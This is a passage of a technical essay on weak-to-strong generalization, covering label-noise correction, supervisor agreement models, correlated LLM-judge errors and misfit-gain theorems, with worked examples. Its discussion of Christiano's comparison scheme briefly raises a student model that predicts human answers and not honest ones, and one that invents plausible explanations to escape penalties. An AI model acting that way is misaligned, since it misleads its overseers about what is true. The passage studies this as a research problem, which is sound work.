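Li and Cai's results concern squared error and students whose outputs depend linearly on the labels, so their figures don't apply to language models. The shift by $h$ still applies, because it changes nothing that any student can observe.

### Known error rates

If the developer knows the error rates, the ambiguity disappears. Solving the formula for $g$ gives the inverse that Menon and colleagues state alongside it:

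$$g(x) = \frac{q(x) - r_0(x)}{1 - r_1(x) - r_0(x)}$$

If a supervisor mislabels 30% of the cases whose true answer is "yes" and 30% of those whose true answer is "no", a probability $q$ of the label "yes" means that the true answer is "yes" with probability $(q - 0.3)/0.4$. A label probability of 70% then means that the true answer is certainly "yes", and one of 58% means that it is "yes" with a probability of 70%.

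A developer can build this correction into the loss. Code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0, and replace each label $y$ with a corrected label

$$U = \frac{y - r_0}{1 - r_1 - r_0}$$

At 30% noise, a "yes" counts as 1.75 and a "no" as −0.75. If the true answer is "yes", the corrected labels average $0.7 \times 1.75 - 0.3 \times 0.75 = 1$. If it is "no", they average $0.3 \times 1.75 - 0.7 \times 0.75 = 0$. Hanada and Futami put $U$ in the place of the label in cross-entropy, a technique they credit to earlier work by Natarajan and colleagues:

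$$-U \ln p - (1 - U) \ln (1 - p)$$

This loss has the same expected value as cross-entropy on clean labels, so its expected value is lowest at $g$ instead of $q$. It is therefore a proper scoring rule for the truth, even though the developer computes it from the supervisor's labels. The substitution works because cross-entropy is an affine function of the label (a linear function plus a constant), so the expected loss depends only on the label's average. In *General Truthfulness Characterizations Via Convex Analysis*, Frongillo and Kash (2012) develop a general theory of truthful scoring for cases where the expected score is affine in whatever the forecaster should report. Their examples include losses for partially labeled data.

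The correction makes the labels more variable. When both error rates equal $r$, a corrected label has variance $r(1-r)/(1-2r)^2$ around the truth. That is 1.3 at 30% noise and about 25 at 45%, so the noisier supervisor has to supply about 19 times as many labels for the same precision. The corrected loss also has no lower bound. For a "yes" label at 30% noise it is $-1.75 \ln p + 0.75 \ln(1-p)$, which falls without limit as $p$ approaches 1, so a student could keep lowering its loss by memorizing individual labels. Hanada and Futami prevent this by keeping predictions away from 0 and 1.

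The wrong error rate can make things worse. The 80/20 supervisor is wrong on 22% of all questions. Suppose the developer measures that figure correctly and applies it everywhere. On a recognizable question, the true answer gets 10% of the labels, and the correction turns this into $(0.10 - 0.22)/0.56 \approx -0.21$. The nearest possible probability is zero, so a student that was 90% confident in the wrong answer is now certain of it. With the right rate for that kind of question, 90%, the formula gives $(0.10 - 0.90)/(1 - 1.80) = 1$, and the student recovers the truth from a supervisor that is nearly always wrong. (Menon and colleagues assume that the two error rates add up to less than 1. With known rates, the algebra requires only that they don't add up to exactly 1, as they do when the school grader passes every long answer.)

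### Several supervisors

A developer could estimate the error rates from agreement between supervisors. In 1979 Dawid and Skene proposed a model in which each supervisor has its own error rates and the supervisors err independently given the true answer. Under these assumptions, the pattern of agreement contains information about accuracy.

Labels from two supervisors are usually not enough to determine how accurate each one is. In an example from Hanada and Futami, half of the true answers are "yes", and the supervisors both say "yes" 31% of the time, both say "no" 31% of the time, and disagree otherwise. Accuracies of 80% and 70% would produce exactly this pattern, and so would 90% and 65%.

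A third supervisor settles it. Suppose again that half of the true answers are "yes", and that each supervisor errs equally often on both kinds. Write $d_i$ for twice supervisor $i$'s accuracy minus 1, so that $d_i$ is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. If supervisors $i$ and $j$ agree on a share $A_{ij}$ of the questions, then

$$2A_{ij} - 1 = d_i\, d_j$$

Suppose we have no true answers and observe only that supervisors 1 and 2 agree 74% of the time, 1 and 3 agree 66%, and 2 and 3 agree 62%. The three products are then 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Multiplying the two that involve supervisor 1 and dividing by the third gives $d_1^2 = 0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24 = 0.64$, so $d_1 = 0.8$ and supervisor 1 is right 90% of the time. The same calculation gives 80% for supervisor 2 and 70% for supervisor 3.

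The square root can also be negative. If $d_1 = -0.8$, the accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%, and the agreement rates are the same. The developer can't rule this out from the labels, so they have to assume that at least one named supervisor does better than chance.

The developer can use the accuracies to weigh conflicting labels. If supervisor 1 says "yes" and the other two say "no", the odds of "yes" to "no" are $0.9 \times 0.2 \times 0.3$ to $0.1 \times 0.8 \times 0.7$, or 54 to 56. The majority says "no", but the model gives "no" a probability of only about 51%.

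The method extends to unequal proportions and error rates. *InstanT* (2023) states a theorem that three informative labels per example are necessary and sufficient to identify error rates that vary from input to input. Hanada and Futami show that two supervisors can be enough if the developer can split the inputs into two suitable groups. The groups must contain different shares of true "yes" answers, and each supervisor must have the same error rates in both groups.

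Correcting the labels helps a lot when the assumptions hold. Hanada and Futami simulated annotators with independent errors on four real datasets and measured how far a model's probabilities were from the true frequencies. On one dataset, ACSIncome, the average gap was 6.6 percentage points before adjustment. Adjusting the probabilities to match the annotators' raw labels widened the gap to 9.2 points, while adjusting them to match the corrected labels narrowed it to 0.8. The correction used error rates estimated only from the annotators' answers. Hanada and Futami then tested photographs that three people had each labeled, where the assumptions might fail. Again, matching the raw labels made the probabilities less accurate, and correction improved them. This second test used only one dataset and a coarse distinction between animals and vehicles.

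### Mistakes that supervisors share

Now suppose that all three supervisors learned history from the answer key that is wrong about the Tudors, the subject of 30% of the questions. They match the key 90%, 80% and 70% of the time, and their departures from it are independent. Their agreement rates are still 74%, 66% and 62%, so the model still estimates their accuracies at 90%, 80% and 70%. These are accuracies against the answer key, which the model has recovered as the hidden "truth". The supervisors' real accuracies are 66%, 62% and 58%.

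Identifying the error rates therefore depends almost entirely on the independence assumption. *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations* (2023) proves that, when examples carry several labels at once, three noisy labels are not enough to identify the error rates if the noisy labels are not independent given the true label.

*Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (Egami and Shin, 2026) weakens the assumption by requiring the supervisors' errors to be independent only among inputs with the same true answer and the same observed features, such as the subject or difficulty of a text. This handles the common case where some documents are hard for every annotator, but not the case of the history student. The supervisors' errors are independent among questions about the Tudors, where their accuracies are 10%, 20% and 30%. But the square-root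 problem recurs within that group, and the usual assumption that supervisors beat chance leads the developer to choose 90%, 80% and 70%. To choose correctly, the developer would already have to know that the supervisors are usually wrong about the Tudors.

Language models, which developers increasingly use as supervisors, share many errors. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that a panel of nine model judges was unanimously wrong on 5.1% of items, 51 in all, where independent errors would have produced fewer than one. About half of the confusions on those items came from choosing "contradiction" too readily. A standard formula converts the average correlation $\rho$ between the errors of $k$ judges into an equivalent number of independent ones:

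$$k_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\rho}$$

Kohli measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured 0.21 among ten judges, which makes them equivalent to about 3.5. As $k$ grows, the formula approaches $1/\rho$, so adding more judges of the same kind to Kohli's panel could never make it equivalent to more than about 2.6. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) found items on which all 32 of its judges disagreed with the human reference labels, with up to 38 such items in one dataset. According to that paper, such clusters can arise because some items are harder than others, even if the models have no bias in common. Shared bias and varying difficulty both violate the simple Dawid–Skene assumption, though Egami and Shin's version can account for difficulty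 if the recorded features capture it.

Logic can expose some shared errors without any clean labels. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) gave two models pairs of claims in which exactly one is true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is greater than 72". If both models accept both claims, they share an error, but if both accept only the false claim, their answers look just like correct ones. When the researchers tested 15 open-weight models, up to 37% of the claims that two models' outputs both accepted were false, and contradictions alone were enough to prove that at least 11% were false. The supervisors with the swapped answer key could pass this check perfectly, since their mistakes are consistent.

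Choosing supervisors from different developers helps only a little. Gorbett and colleagues also tested simple classifiers that read the models' internal activations. With one type of classifier, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation between errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type, that share rose slightly.

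### What clean labels add

Egami and Shin explain that a method has to make assumptions about how the supervisor errs unless it uses clean labels. In Li and Cai's pair of worlds, one exact clean label would be enough to tell which world is real, because the two candidate truths have opposite signs on every input. In general the truth could be anything, and the number of clean labels needed depends on the decision being made.

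To decide whether training on one supervisor's labels beats using the supervisor directly, Li and Cai show that the number required is of the order

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{\gamma^2} \ln \frac{1}{\delta}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the noise in the clean labels, $\gamma$ is the margin the developer wants to detect (after allowing for how informative each label is), and $\delta$ is the acceptable chance of a wrong decision. Halving the margin quadruples the number. Making this decision for $m$ supervisors at once adds at most a term that grows with $\ln m$. In their simulations, about 100 clean labels were enough for supervisors that all raised the same question, whether there were 2 or 256 of them. For supervisors that raised unrelated questions, the number rose from 175 to 749.

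To decide how to weight $m$ supervisors, a developer can use $n$ clean labels to estimate the best mixture. The student's expected squared error then exceeds that of the best mixture by at most

$$\frac{v^2 (m-1)}{n}$$

where $v^2$ is a bound on the average squared clean label for any input. Li and Cai prove a lower bound of the same order for the worst case, so no cleverer method could do much better without further assumptions. In the two-worlds example, $v^2$ is 2.25 for exact labels, and 100 of them keep the excess below 0.023. Without any, it is at least 0.25 in one of the worlds.

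The formula contains the number of supervisors but not the size of the student. The developer uses clean labels only to choose among supervisors, which takes far less information than teaching the student the task. If the developer also knows how the supervisors learned, the factor $m-1$ can shrink. Under an independence condition like Dawid and Skene's, adapted to the student, choosing the weights depends on only one unknown number, and the bound falls to $v^2/n$ however many supervisors there are. Even then, the developer can't tell from the supervisors' labels whether training the student is worthwhile at all.

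These bounds are averages over inputs, and randomly chosen clean labels can miss a rare kind of input. If recognizable questions make up 0.2% of the data, a random sample of 1,000 clean labels has a 13.5% chance of containing none of them. A developer who suspects that the supervisor is often wrong on a particular kind of input should use the clean labels there. If the supervisor is wrong on 90% of recognizable questions, ten clean labels on those questions would almost certainly show that it is usually wrong on them.

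I think the larger difficulty is that clean labels exist only for questions somebody can answer. A software company can pay experts to recheck a sample of ordinary code reviews, but it can't buy clean labels for flaws that no available expert would notice. Clean labels on easier code help with those flaws only if the supervisor makes the same kinds of errors on easy and hard code.

### Penalizing only clear mistakes

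Christiano suggested asking the supervisor to compare answers, which is easier than giving the right one. The developer would sample two answers from the student and ask the supervisor whether one is *unambiguously* worse. If the supervisor is confident that one is, training would push the student away from that answer. Otherwise, the comparison would not affect training.

Under this scheme, a truthful answer incurs no loss unless the supervisor confidently rejects it. Predicting what a person would say also incurs no loss, so the aim is for truthful answering and prediction to tie for the lowest loss. The scheme also removes the penalty for unexpected wording, because a correct answer phrased differently isn't clearly worse than the supervisor's own version.

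In the school example, the scheme works if the grader declines to judge long answers, because the 80 mistaken marks then never enter the training file. If the grader passes those answers with full confidence, the scheme changes nothing. The scheme therefore replaces assumptions about error rates or independence with the assumption that the supervisor knows when its judgment is unreliable. This assumption is weaker than requiring correct labels. It may be realistic for a tired grader, but not for one who learned from the wrong answer key.

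The scheme also has little tolerance for labeling errors. Suppose that one comparison in 1,000 confidently penalizes a truthful answer, adding 1 nat of loss. By the ideal Bayesian calculation, these penalties would cancel a 1,000-bit preference for the truth after about 693,000 comparisons. Christiano recognized this problem and thought that perfect agreement between the labels and the truth seemed impossible.

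Christiano hoped for labels that "aren't wrong in any way that the model can identify". If a person counts the chairs in a room and overlooks one behind a table, the mistake does no harm when the student can't see the chair either. It matters only if the student knows about the chair and understands why the person missed it. In that case the developer could ask the student to explain the mistake, and the supervisor would only need to find the explanation plausible to withdraw the penalty. A student might learn to invent such explanations. Christiano replied that training wouldn't penalize plausible invented explanations but wouldn't favor them either, so the outcome would again depend on inductive bias.

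He described some of the steps needed to reduce errors further as more like hopes than algorithms. In a comment on the idea, he wrote that it still had many problems and that it wasn't obvious to him whether the problem could be solved at all. He was more optimistic about handling a few wrong labels, since machine learning offers many possible approaches to that. He worried more that a student would fail to learn to answer honestly even from perfect data.

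That worry is justified, because the prior determines the outcome when two students tie on loss. *Answering questions honestly instead of predicting human answers* examines in detail a separate proposal by Christiano for removing the prior's preference for predicting people. The post assumes that honest answers already reach zero loss, though it notes that getting a good enough dataset for this is nontrivial. In one version of the proposal, the prior favors students whose honest answers match their predictions of a person's answers wherever that person ought to understand the question. A student can satisfy this condition by modeling a person who understands nothing, an objection the post considers basically fatal to this version.

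## Students that cannot represent the supervisor's errors

If a student cannot represent all of the supervisor's mistakes, it leaves some of them out even when it fits the labels as well as it can. It can then be more accurate than its supervisor without training on any clean labels.

Suppose a supervisor scores essays. Let $a$ be $+1$ for a well-argued essay and $-1$ for a badly argued one, and let $b$ be $+1$ for a long essay and $-1$ for a short one. Half of the essays are well argued, half are long, and the two features are independent. Well-argued essays deserve 60 points and the others 40, so the correct score is $50 + 10a$. The supervisor gives $50 + 14a + 3b$, exaggerating the difference in quality and rewarding length. The supervisor's error is $4a + 3b$, with a mean square of $16 + 9 = 25$.

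A student that can use $a$ but not $b$ fits these labels best with $50 + 14a$, which has a mean squared error of 16 against true quality. Its misfit, the remaining disagreement with the labels, has a mean square of 9. The student's error is lower than the supervisor's by the same amount. The student still exaggerates quality, because it can represent that mistake of the supervisor's. If the developer lets it use $b$ as well, it fits every label exactly with $50 + 14a + 3b$. The misfit and the improvement over the supervisor both fall to zero, and the student's error rises to 25.

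### Training as projection

We can picture each function as a point, with the squared distance between two points equal to the mean squared difference between their outputs. The functions that the student can express form a region, which in the example is the line of functions $50 + ca$. With unlimited labels, training that reaches the lowest squared error ends at the point in the region closest to the supervisor, called the projection of the supervisor onto the region. In the example, the projection lies 4 from the truth along the line, and the supervisor lies 3 from the projection, at a right angle to the line. By Pythagoras's theorem, the supervisor is 5 from the truth.

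Charikar, Pabbaraju and Shiragur (2024), in *Quantifying the Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a general version. Write $f$ for the student's output, $y$ for the supervisor's label and $y^*$ for the truth. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[(f - y^*)^2] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[(y - y^*)^2] - \mathbb{E}[(f - y)^2]$$

so the student improves on its supervisor by at least the misfit. The theorem requires that the student's class of functions contain the truth and be convex, meaning that any weighted average of two functions in the class is also in the class. Training must also find the function in the class with the lowest expected loss. The theorem assumes nothing about the supervisor.

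To prove it, write $y - y^*$ as $(y - f) + (f - y^*)$ and square:

$$\mathbb{E}[(y - y^*)^2] = \mathbb{E}[(y - f)^2] + \mathbb{E}[(f - y^*)^2] + 2\,\mathbb{E}[(y - f)(f - y^*)]$$

The inequality follows if the last term is not negative. Because the class is convex and contains the truth, the student could move a small fraction $h$ of the way from $f$ toward $y^*$. That would change its loss by

$$-2h\,\mathbb{E}[(y - f)(y^* - f)] + h^2\,\mathbb{E}[(y^* - f)^2]$$

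Since $f$ has the lowest loss, this change can't be negative. For very small $h$ the first part dominates, so $\mathbb{E}[(y - f)(y^* - f)]$ must be zero or less. The last term of the expansion is therefore zero or more.

The gain can exceed the misfit when the class has a boundary. If the student's coefficient on $a$ can be at most 12, it outputs $50 + 12a$. Its misfit is $4 + 9 = 13$, but its error is 4, so the gain is 21.

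It matters both that the class contains the truth and that it is convex. If the student can use length but not quality, the class does not contain the truth. The student outputs $50 + 3b$, and its error is 109 despite a misfit of 196. If the student can output only $50 + 10a$ or $50 + 17a$, the class contains the truth but is not convex. The correct function, $50 + 10a$, has a misfit of 25, while $50 + 17a$ has a misfit of only 18, so training selects $50 + 17a$, which has an error of 49.

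Charikar and colleagues also allow the truth to lie slightly outside the class. If the best function in the class has squared error $\varepsilon$, the guarantee weakens by a term of order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. With a finite number $n$ of labels, it weakens further by terms that shrink like $n^{-1/4}$, so halving those terms takes 16 times as many labels.

The convexity condition holds when a developer freezes a pretrained network and trains only its last linear layer, because an average of two linear functions is linear. On this view, a model is strong if its internal features make the correct answer easy to express as a linear function.

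### How closely gain followed misfit

Charikar and colleagues first tested the theorem on artificial data, where they knew the truth. They built 100 tasks from the features of a random network and pretrained a two-layer supervisor and an eight-layer student on other tasks of the same kind. For each task, they then trained the student's last layer on the supervisor's labels. The gain nearly equaled the misfit, both when they gave the student the true features and when it had to learn them. The gain also followed the misfit when they added a nonlinear function after the last layer, which makes the class non-convex.

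Next they predicted properties of molecules, such as solubility. The student was a 12-layer transformer pretrained on molecules, and the supervisors were eight much smaller transformers of different widths. The theorem suggests choosing among the eight resulting students by subtracting each student's misfit from its supervisor's error and taking the student with the smallest difference. Up to the correction terms, this difference is an upper limit on the student's error.

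| Dataset | Supervisor's error minus misfit, for the chosen student | Chosen student's error | Lowest error of the eight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lipop | 0.90 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| ESOL | −0.89 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| FreeSolv | −0.16 | 5.00 | 3.84 |

The rule found the best student on two of the three datasets, so misfit was a fairly good guide to which student to use. But it overstated how much each student had gained. All 24 had a higher average error than the calculated limit, and for five of them the limit was negative, which is impossible for a squared error. Charikar and colleagues conclude from the negative values that the correction terms are not negligible.

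Misfit also measures only how much the student and supervisor disagree, not which is right. When Charikar and colleagues swapped the roles, so that a model with good features labeled data for one with poor features, the misfit matched how much less accurate the student was than its supervisor. The same thing happened without a swap when they pretrained on only five tasks with 250 examples each, instead of ten tasks with 2,000 each. The two-layer supervisor then learned better features than the eight-layer student, and the student did worse than its supervisor.

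### The part of the error that a student inherits

Li and Cai replace the inequality with an exact account for squared error and students that project onto a linear class. Let $A$ be the error that the student would have after training on unlimited clean labels. It is zero only if the class contains the truth. Split the supervisor's error into a part that the student can represent and a part at right angles to everything it can represent. Then

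$$\text{student's error} = A + \text{representable part}$$

$$\text{gain} = \text{unrepresentable part} - A$$

Two supervisors with the same accuracy can therefore produce very different students. Suppose both have an error of 5, and $A = 2$:

| Supervisor | Representable part | Unrepresentable part | Student's error | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly errs in ways the student can't copy | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 |
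| Mostly errs in ways the student can copy | 4 | 1 | 6 | −1 |

A developer who knows only that the supervisor's error is 5 and that $A$ is 2 can't tell whether training the student will help, because the student's error could be anything from 2 to 7.

A less accurate supervisor can be the better choice. If its error is 8 but the student cannot represent 7.5 of that, the student's error is only 2.5. Among simulated supervisors, Li and Cai found a rank correlation of 0.70 between accuracy and usefulness to the student when the errors had no preferred direction, and 0.34 when they did. They chose the simulation to bring out the effect, and do not say how often it occurs in practice.

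Misfit can overstate the gain. If the class doesn't contain the truth, the student fails to fit some of the supervisor's *correct* judgments, and these failures add to the misfit. Suppose that, in the table's first row, the unrepresentable parts of the truth and the error are uncorrelated. The misfit is then $2 + 4 = 6$, although the gain is only 2. A developer can measure misfit from the labels but can't tell how much of it is discarded truth, because labels alone can't separate truth from error.

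### Cross-entropy with the arguments reversed

Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend the theorem to cross-entropy by proving it for all Bregman divergences. Each of these comes from a strictly convex function $\phi$:

$$D_\phi(u, v) = \phi(u) - \phi(v) - \nabla\phi(v) \cdot (u - v)$$

This is the height of $\phi$ at $u$ above its tangent at $v$. Choosing $\phi(u) = \|u\|^2$ gives squared distance, and choosing negative entropy gives the KL divergence. A version of Pythagoras's theorem holds for all such divergences, but the order of the arguments matters because most are not symmetric.

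Let $g$ be the true probabilities, $q$ the supervisor's and $p$ the student's. If the class is convex and contains $g$, and $p$ minimizes $\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]$ within the class, then

$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, p)] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(g \,\|\, q)] - \mathbb{E}[\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q)]$$

The left side is the student's excess loss on true labels, so the student's cross-entropy against the truth falls by at least the misfit. But this student minimizes a KL divergence with its own output first. Ordinary training on soft labels minimizes $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, p)$, which has the supervisor's output first, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

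A small example shows the difference. The supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 90% on half of the questions and 50% on the other half. The student can't tell the two halves apart, so it has to give one probability throughout, and the true probability is 80% on every question. Ordinary training averages the supervisor's probabilities, while reversed training averages the logarithms of its odds:

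| Quantity minimized | Student's probability of "yes" | Misfit (nats) | Gain (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| $\mathrm{KL}(\text{student} \,\|\, \text{supervisor})$ | 75% | 0.112 | 0.112 |
| $\mathrm{KL}(\text{supervisor} \,\|\, \text{student})$, as in ordinary training | 70% | 0.102 | 0.093 |

With ordinary training, the gain is smaller than the misfit. The theorem rules this out for reversed training. But reversed training isn't always more accurate, since ordinary training would find the true probability exactly if it were 70%.

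Ordinary training keeps a weaker guarantee under the same two conditions. At its minimum, moving toward the truth can't lower the loss, and this implies $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_y g\,q/p\big] \le 1$. Because the logarithm is concave,

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y g \ln \frac{q}{p}\Big] \;\le\; \ln \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_y g\,\frac{q}{p}\Big] \;\le\; 0$$

The left side is the student's expected loss on true labels minus the supervisor's, so the student does at least as well as its supervisor. However, the gain is no longer guaranteed to be at least as large as the misfit.

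Real classifiers rarely meet the convexity condition. For example, the average of two logistic regressions is usually not a logistic regression. Mulgund and Pabbaraju therefore train a weighted average of $k$ logistic regressions. They prove that the inequality then holds up to an error of order $\sqrt{c/k}$, where $c$ is the number of possible answers.

The experiments testing this used $k = 100$. The smallest GPT-2 model labeled four text datasets for three larger GPT-2 models, and AlexNet, an early image classifier, labeled two image datasets for stronger vision models. Every GPT-2 student had a lower test loss than its supervisor, and the larger students had higher misfit and lower loss. On three of the four text datasets, accuracy never fell as student size increased.

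The gain did not match the theory, however, because it was consistently smaller than the misfit. Mulgund and Pabbaraju found that even students trained on true labels kept a considerable test loss, so the students could not represent the truth exactly. When they measured errors against the best student trained on true labels, rather than the true labels themselves, gain and misfit agreed much better. That supports the theorem, but only by redefining the truth as something the student can represent. Increasing $k$ from 1 to 100 also narrowed the gap between gain and misfit on every dataset except ImageNet, which has 1,000 possible answers and therefore a much larger error term.

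### Doing without convexity

Xu and colleagues remove both conditions on the class. They average over the randomness in training the supervisor and the student, and prove the same kind of inequality with a residual added on the right side. The residual is the student's distance from the truth multiplied by its distance from the average of all the supervisors that could have produced that student.

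In the essay example, suppose half of the possible supervisors add 3 points for length and the other half subtract 3. Both kinds produce the student $50 + 14a$, which is also the supervisors' average. The residual is therefore zero, and the inequality gives the student's exact error, $25 - 9 = 16$. Now suppose they all add 3 points for length. Their average is $50 + 14a + 3b$, and the residual rises to 24. The student's error is still 16, but the inequality only shows that it is at most 40. The theorem is therefore most informative when the errors that the student can't represent vary between supervisors, and least informative when all supervisors share them.

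When the supervisor's output is the first argument of the KL divergence, as in ordinary training, their inequality bounds $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, g)$ instead of the usual loss on true labels. This divergence is infinite whenever the truth is certain and the student isn't, so the bound is of little use for questions with definite answers.

### Mistakes that spread to similar inputs

In the theorems about misfit, the student can't represent a function that matches its supervisor. *Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Sontag and Vijayaraghavan, 2024) describes how this can happen in classification. If a student treats similar inputs alike, it can't copy a mistake on one of them without also getting its neighbors wrong. Suppose a film review has ten paraphrases, the supervisor labels nine of them correctly, and the student has to give all ten the same answer. The student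 gets a lower loss by answering correctly, because it then disagrees with one label instead of nine.

The argument needs mislabeled inputs to have correctly labeled neighbors. To state this precisely, let $\mathcal{N}(U)$ be the set of all neighbors of inputs in $U$, where neighbors might be paraphrases of each other. Take the inputs with one particular true answer, and let $B$ be those that the supervisor labels correctly and $A$ those it mislabels. The data satisfy $(c, q)$-expansion on $(A, B)$ if every subset $U$ of $B$ that makes up more than a share $q$ of it has

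$$P(\mathcal{N}(U) \mid A) > c\,P(U \mid B)$$

The proof needs this only for sets of inputs that some student in the class could get right.

Suppose $c = 0.8$, the supervisor mislabels 10% of these inputs, and the student always gives neighbors the same answer. If the student gets 95% of the correctly labeled inputs right, the neighbors of those inputs include more than $0.8 \times 95\% = 76\%$ of the mislabeled ones, so the student also gets these right. Its error is then below $0.9 \times 5\% + 0.1 \times 24\% = 6.9\%$, compared with the supervisor's 10%.

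In general, let $\alpha$ be the supervisor's error rate on inputs with this true answer, which must be below one half. For a student that treats all neighbors alike, Lang and colleagues prove under some further conditions that

$$\text{student's error} \;\le\; \text{disagreement with labels} + \alpha\left(1 - \tfrac{3}{2}c\right)$$

The result also extends to students that give *most* inputs the same answer as most of those inputs' neighbors, a more realistic assumption for neural networks.

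Whether a student can copy its supervisor's mistakes depends on the student's features. Lang and colleagues use a supervisor that calls a film review positive if "incredible" occurs more often than "horrible", negative if it occurs less often, and otherwise gives no label. A student that counts words can put all its weight on those two words. It has zero loss and repeats every mistake, but it can't tell which of the unlabeled reviews are positive. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT, a pretrained model that turns sentences into lists of numbers, can't isolate the two words as easily.

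They trained the SentenceBERT student on reviews from the film site IMDb and estimated the expansion by having language models paraphrase reviews. The student's figures are the worst of five training runs:

| True sentiment | Estimated $c$ | Supervisor's error | Student's disagreement with labels | Predicted limit on student's error | Student's error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negative | 0.85 | 11% | 12% | 5% | 4% |
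| Positive | 0.50 | 33% | 29% | 37% | 35% |

The predicted limits come from a tighter version of the formula. On negative reviews, the student corrected most of the supervisor's mistakes. Among positive reviews, the mislabeled ones had fewer suitable neighbors. The theory did not predict a gain there, and the student did slightly worse than the supervisor. On reviews the supervisor had left unlabeled, the student's error was 16% for negative reviews and 29% for positive ones, much better than guessing.

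This is a single small test, and the limits are not strict guarantees. Finding the set of inputs with the lowest expansion is computationally intractable, so Lang and colleagues trained many students on different samples and used the lowest expansion they found. The true minimum may be lower, which would make the limits too optimistic.

Expansion fails for the supervisor whose answer key is wrong about the Tudors. If a question's neighbors are its paraphrases, every neighbor of a question about the Tudors is also about the Tudors, and the supervisor mislabels them all. No mislabeled question has a correctly labeled neighbor, so $c$ is zero. Treating paraphrases alike only makes the student repeat the mistake more consistently.

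### What happens as capacity grows

Medvedev, Lyu and colleagues (2025) object in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization Even in Random Feature Networks, Provably* that these results don't establish weak-to-strong generalization in a strict sense. The theorems explicitly prevent the student from fitting its supervisor's function, so it is unclear whether the student is the stronger model or just has a different inductive bias.

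I think the objection is right about capacity but doesn't show that the gains are unimportant. The essay student that can't use length does better because it has strictly less capacity than one that can. But a model can be better in a useful sense without being able to reproduce everything a worse model does. A linear classifier on SentenceBERT has much richer information about meaning than a rule that counts two words, even if it can't imitate the rule exactly. Charikar and colleagues accept part of the objection when they propose defining "weak" and "strong" by the quality of a model's features rather than by how many functions it can express.

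The objection matters more for whether the gains will last as students become more capable. In Li and Cai's account, when features are independent, each feature the student can't use adds the square of the truth's coefficient on that feature to the student's error, and each feature it can use adds the square of the supervisor's error on that feature. A new feature therefore helps only if the truth depends on it more strongly than the supervisor's error does. In the essay example, a student with no features gives every essay 50 points and has an error of 100. Adding quality reduces the error to 16, and then adding length raises it to 25, the same as the supervisor's. More capacity helps until the student can represent most of the truth, and then starts to hurt as the student learns the supervisor's mistakes.

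The larger GPT-2 students did better, but this need not contradict the theorems, because Mulgund and Pabbaraju froze the pretrained networks and trained only simple classifiers on top. A larger pretrained network can provide features that make the truth easier to express without making the supervisor's mistakes equally easy to express. The theorems concern the capacity of the part being trained, given its features, and a model's total size is a poor measure of that capacity.

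When a developer trains all of a large model's parameters, the student can represent far more functions. Mulgund and Pabbaraju point out that if these include the supervisor's own function, their method returns the supervisor, with a misfit and a gain of zero. The supervisor's function also minimizes ordinary cross-entropy. A penalty on large weights can prevent an exact fit. In an example from Xu and colleagues with such a penalty, the misfit stays above zero however large the student becomes, and the student outperforms its supervisor. Without a penalty, a student that can represent its supervisor's function outperforms it only if training ends before the fit is complete. In the random-feature networks that Medvedev and colleagues studied, students much wider than their supervisors outperformed them when training stopped early, but matched their supervisors' error when training ran to convergence.

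## Early stopping, regularization and limited data

Even a student with enough capacity to copy its supervisor exactly learns some parts of the supervisor's behavior sooner than others. If it learns the truth before it learns the supervisor's mistakes, a developer who stops training in between gets a student that is better than its supervisor.

### Learning the truth before the mistakes

Take a student with one weight, whose output is $wz$, where $z$ is a feature of the input with mean zero and variance $k$. The supervisor's label is $\beta z$. Half the expected squared error is $\tfrac{1}{2}k(w - \beta)^2$, so the gradient is $k(w - \beta)$. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a weight that starts at zero follows

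$$w(t) = \beta\,(1 - e^{-kt})$$

After training for time $t$, the student has learned a fraction $1 - e^{-kt}$ of this component. With several uncorrelated features, each weight follows its own curve, and the weights on the features that vary most converge fastest.

Suppose the supervisor's labels are the truth, with size 1, plus an uncorrelated error of size 0.3. (Sizes here are root mean squares.) The supervisor's squared error is then 0.09. If the student learns the truth at rate 1 and the error at rate 0.01, its own squared error is

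$$\underbrace{e^{-2t}}_{\text{truth not yet learned}} + \underbrace{0.09\,(1 - e^{-0.01t})^2}_{\text{mistakes already learned}}$$

At $t = 10$ the student has learned almost all of the truth and 9.5% of the error, so its squared error is about 0.0008. With unlimited time, its squared error rises to 0.09. The developer can get some benefit without precise timing, because although the error is lowest around $t = 5$, the student is more accurate than its supervisor at any time after about $t = 1.2$.

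With the two rates swapped, the student at $t = 10$ has learned nearly all of the supervisor's mistakes and less than a tenth of the truth, and its squared error is about 0.91. No stopping time gives a lower error than the supervisor's. If the rates are equal, the best stopping time reduces the squared error only from 0.09 to 0.083. A large gain from early stopping therefore requires the student to learn the truth well before the mistakes.

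Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that order. In experiments by Burns and colleagues, for example, students quickly learned the errors placed on the longest prompts.

Early stopping also can't separate a mistake from the truth if the student learns both through the same feature. The essay supervisor exaggerates differences in quality and rewards length, giving $50 + 14a + 3b$ where the correct score is $50 + 10a$. Suppose a student starts at 50 and learns quality at rate 1 and length at rate 0.01. At $t = 10$ it gives about $50 + 14a + 0.3b$, and its squared error is about 16.1, almost the same as if it couldn't use length at all.

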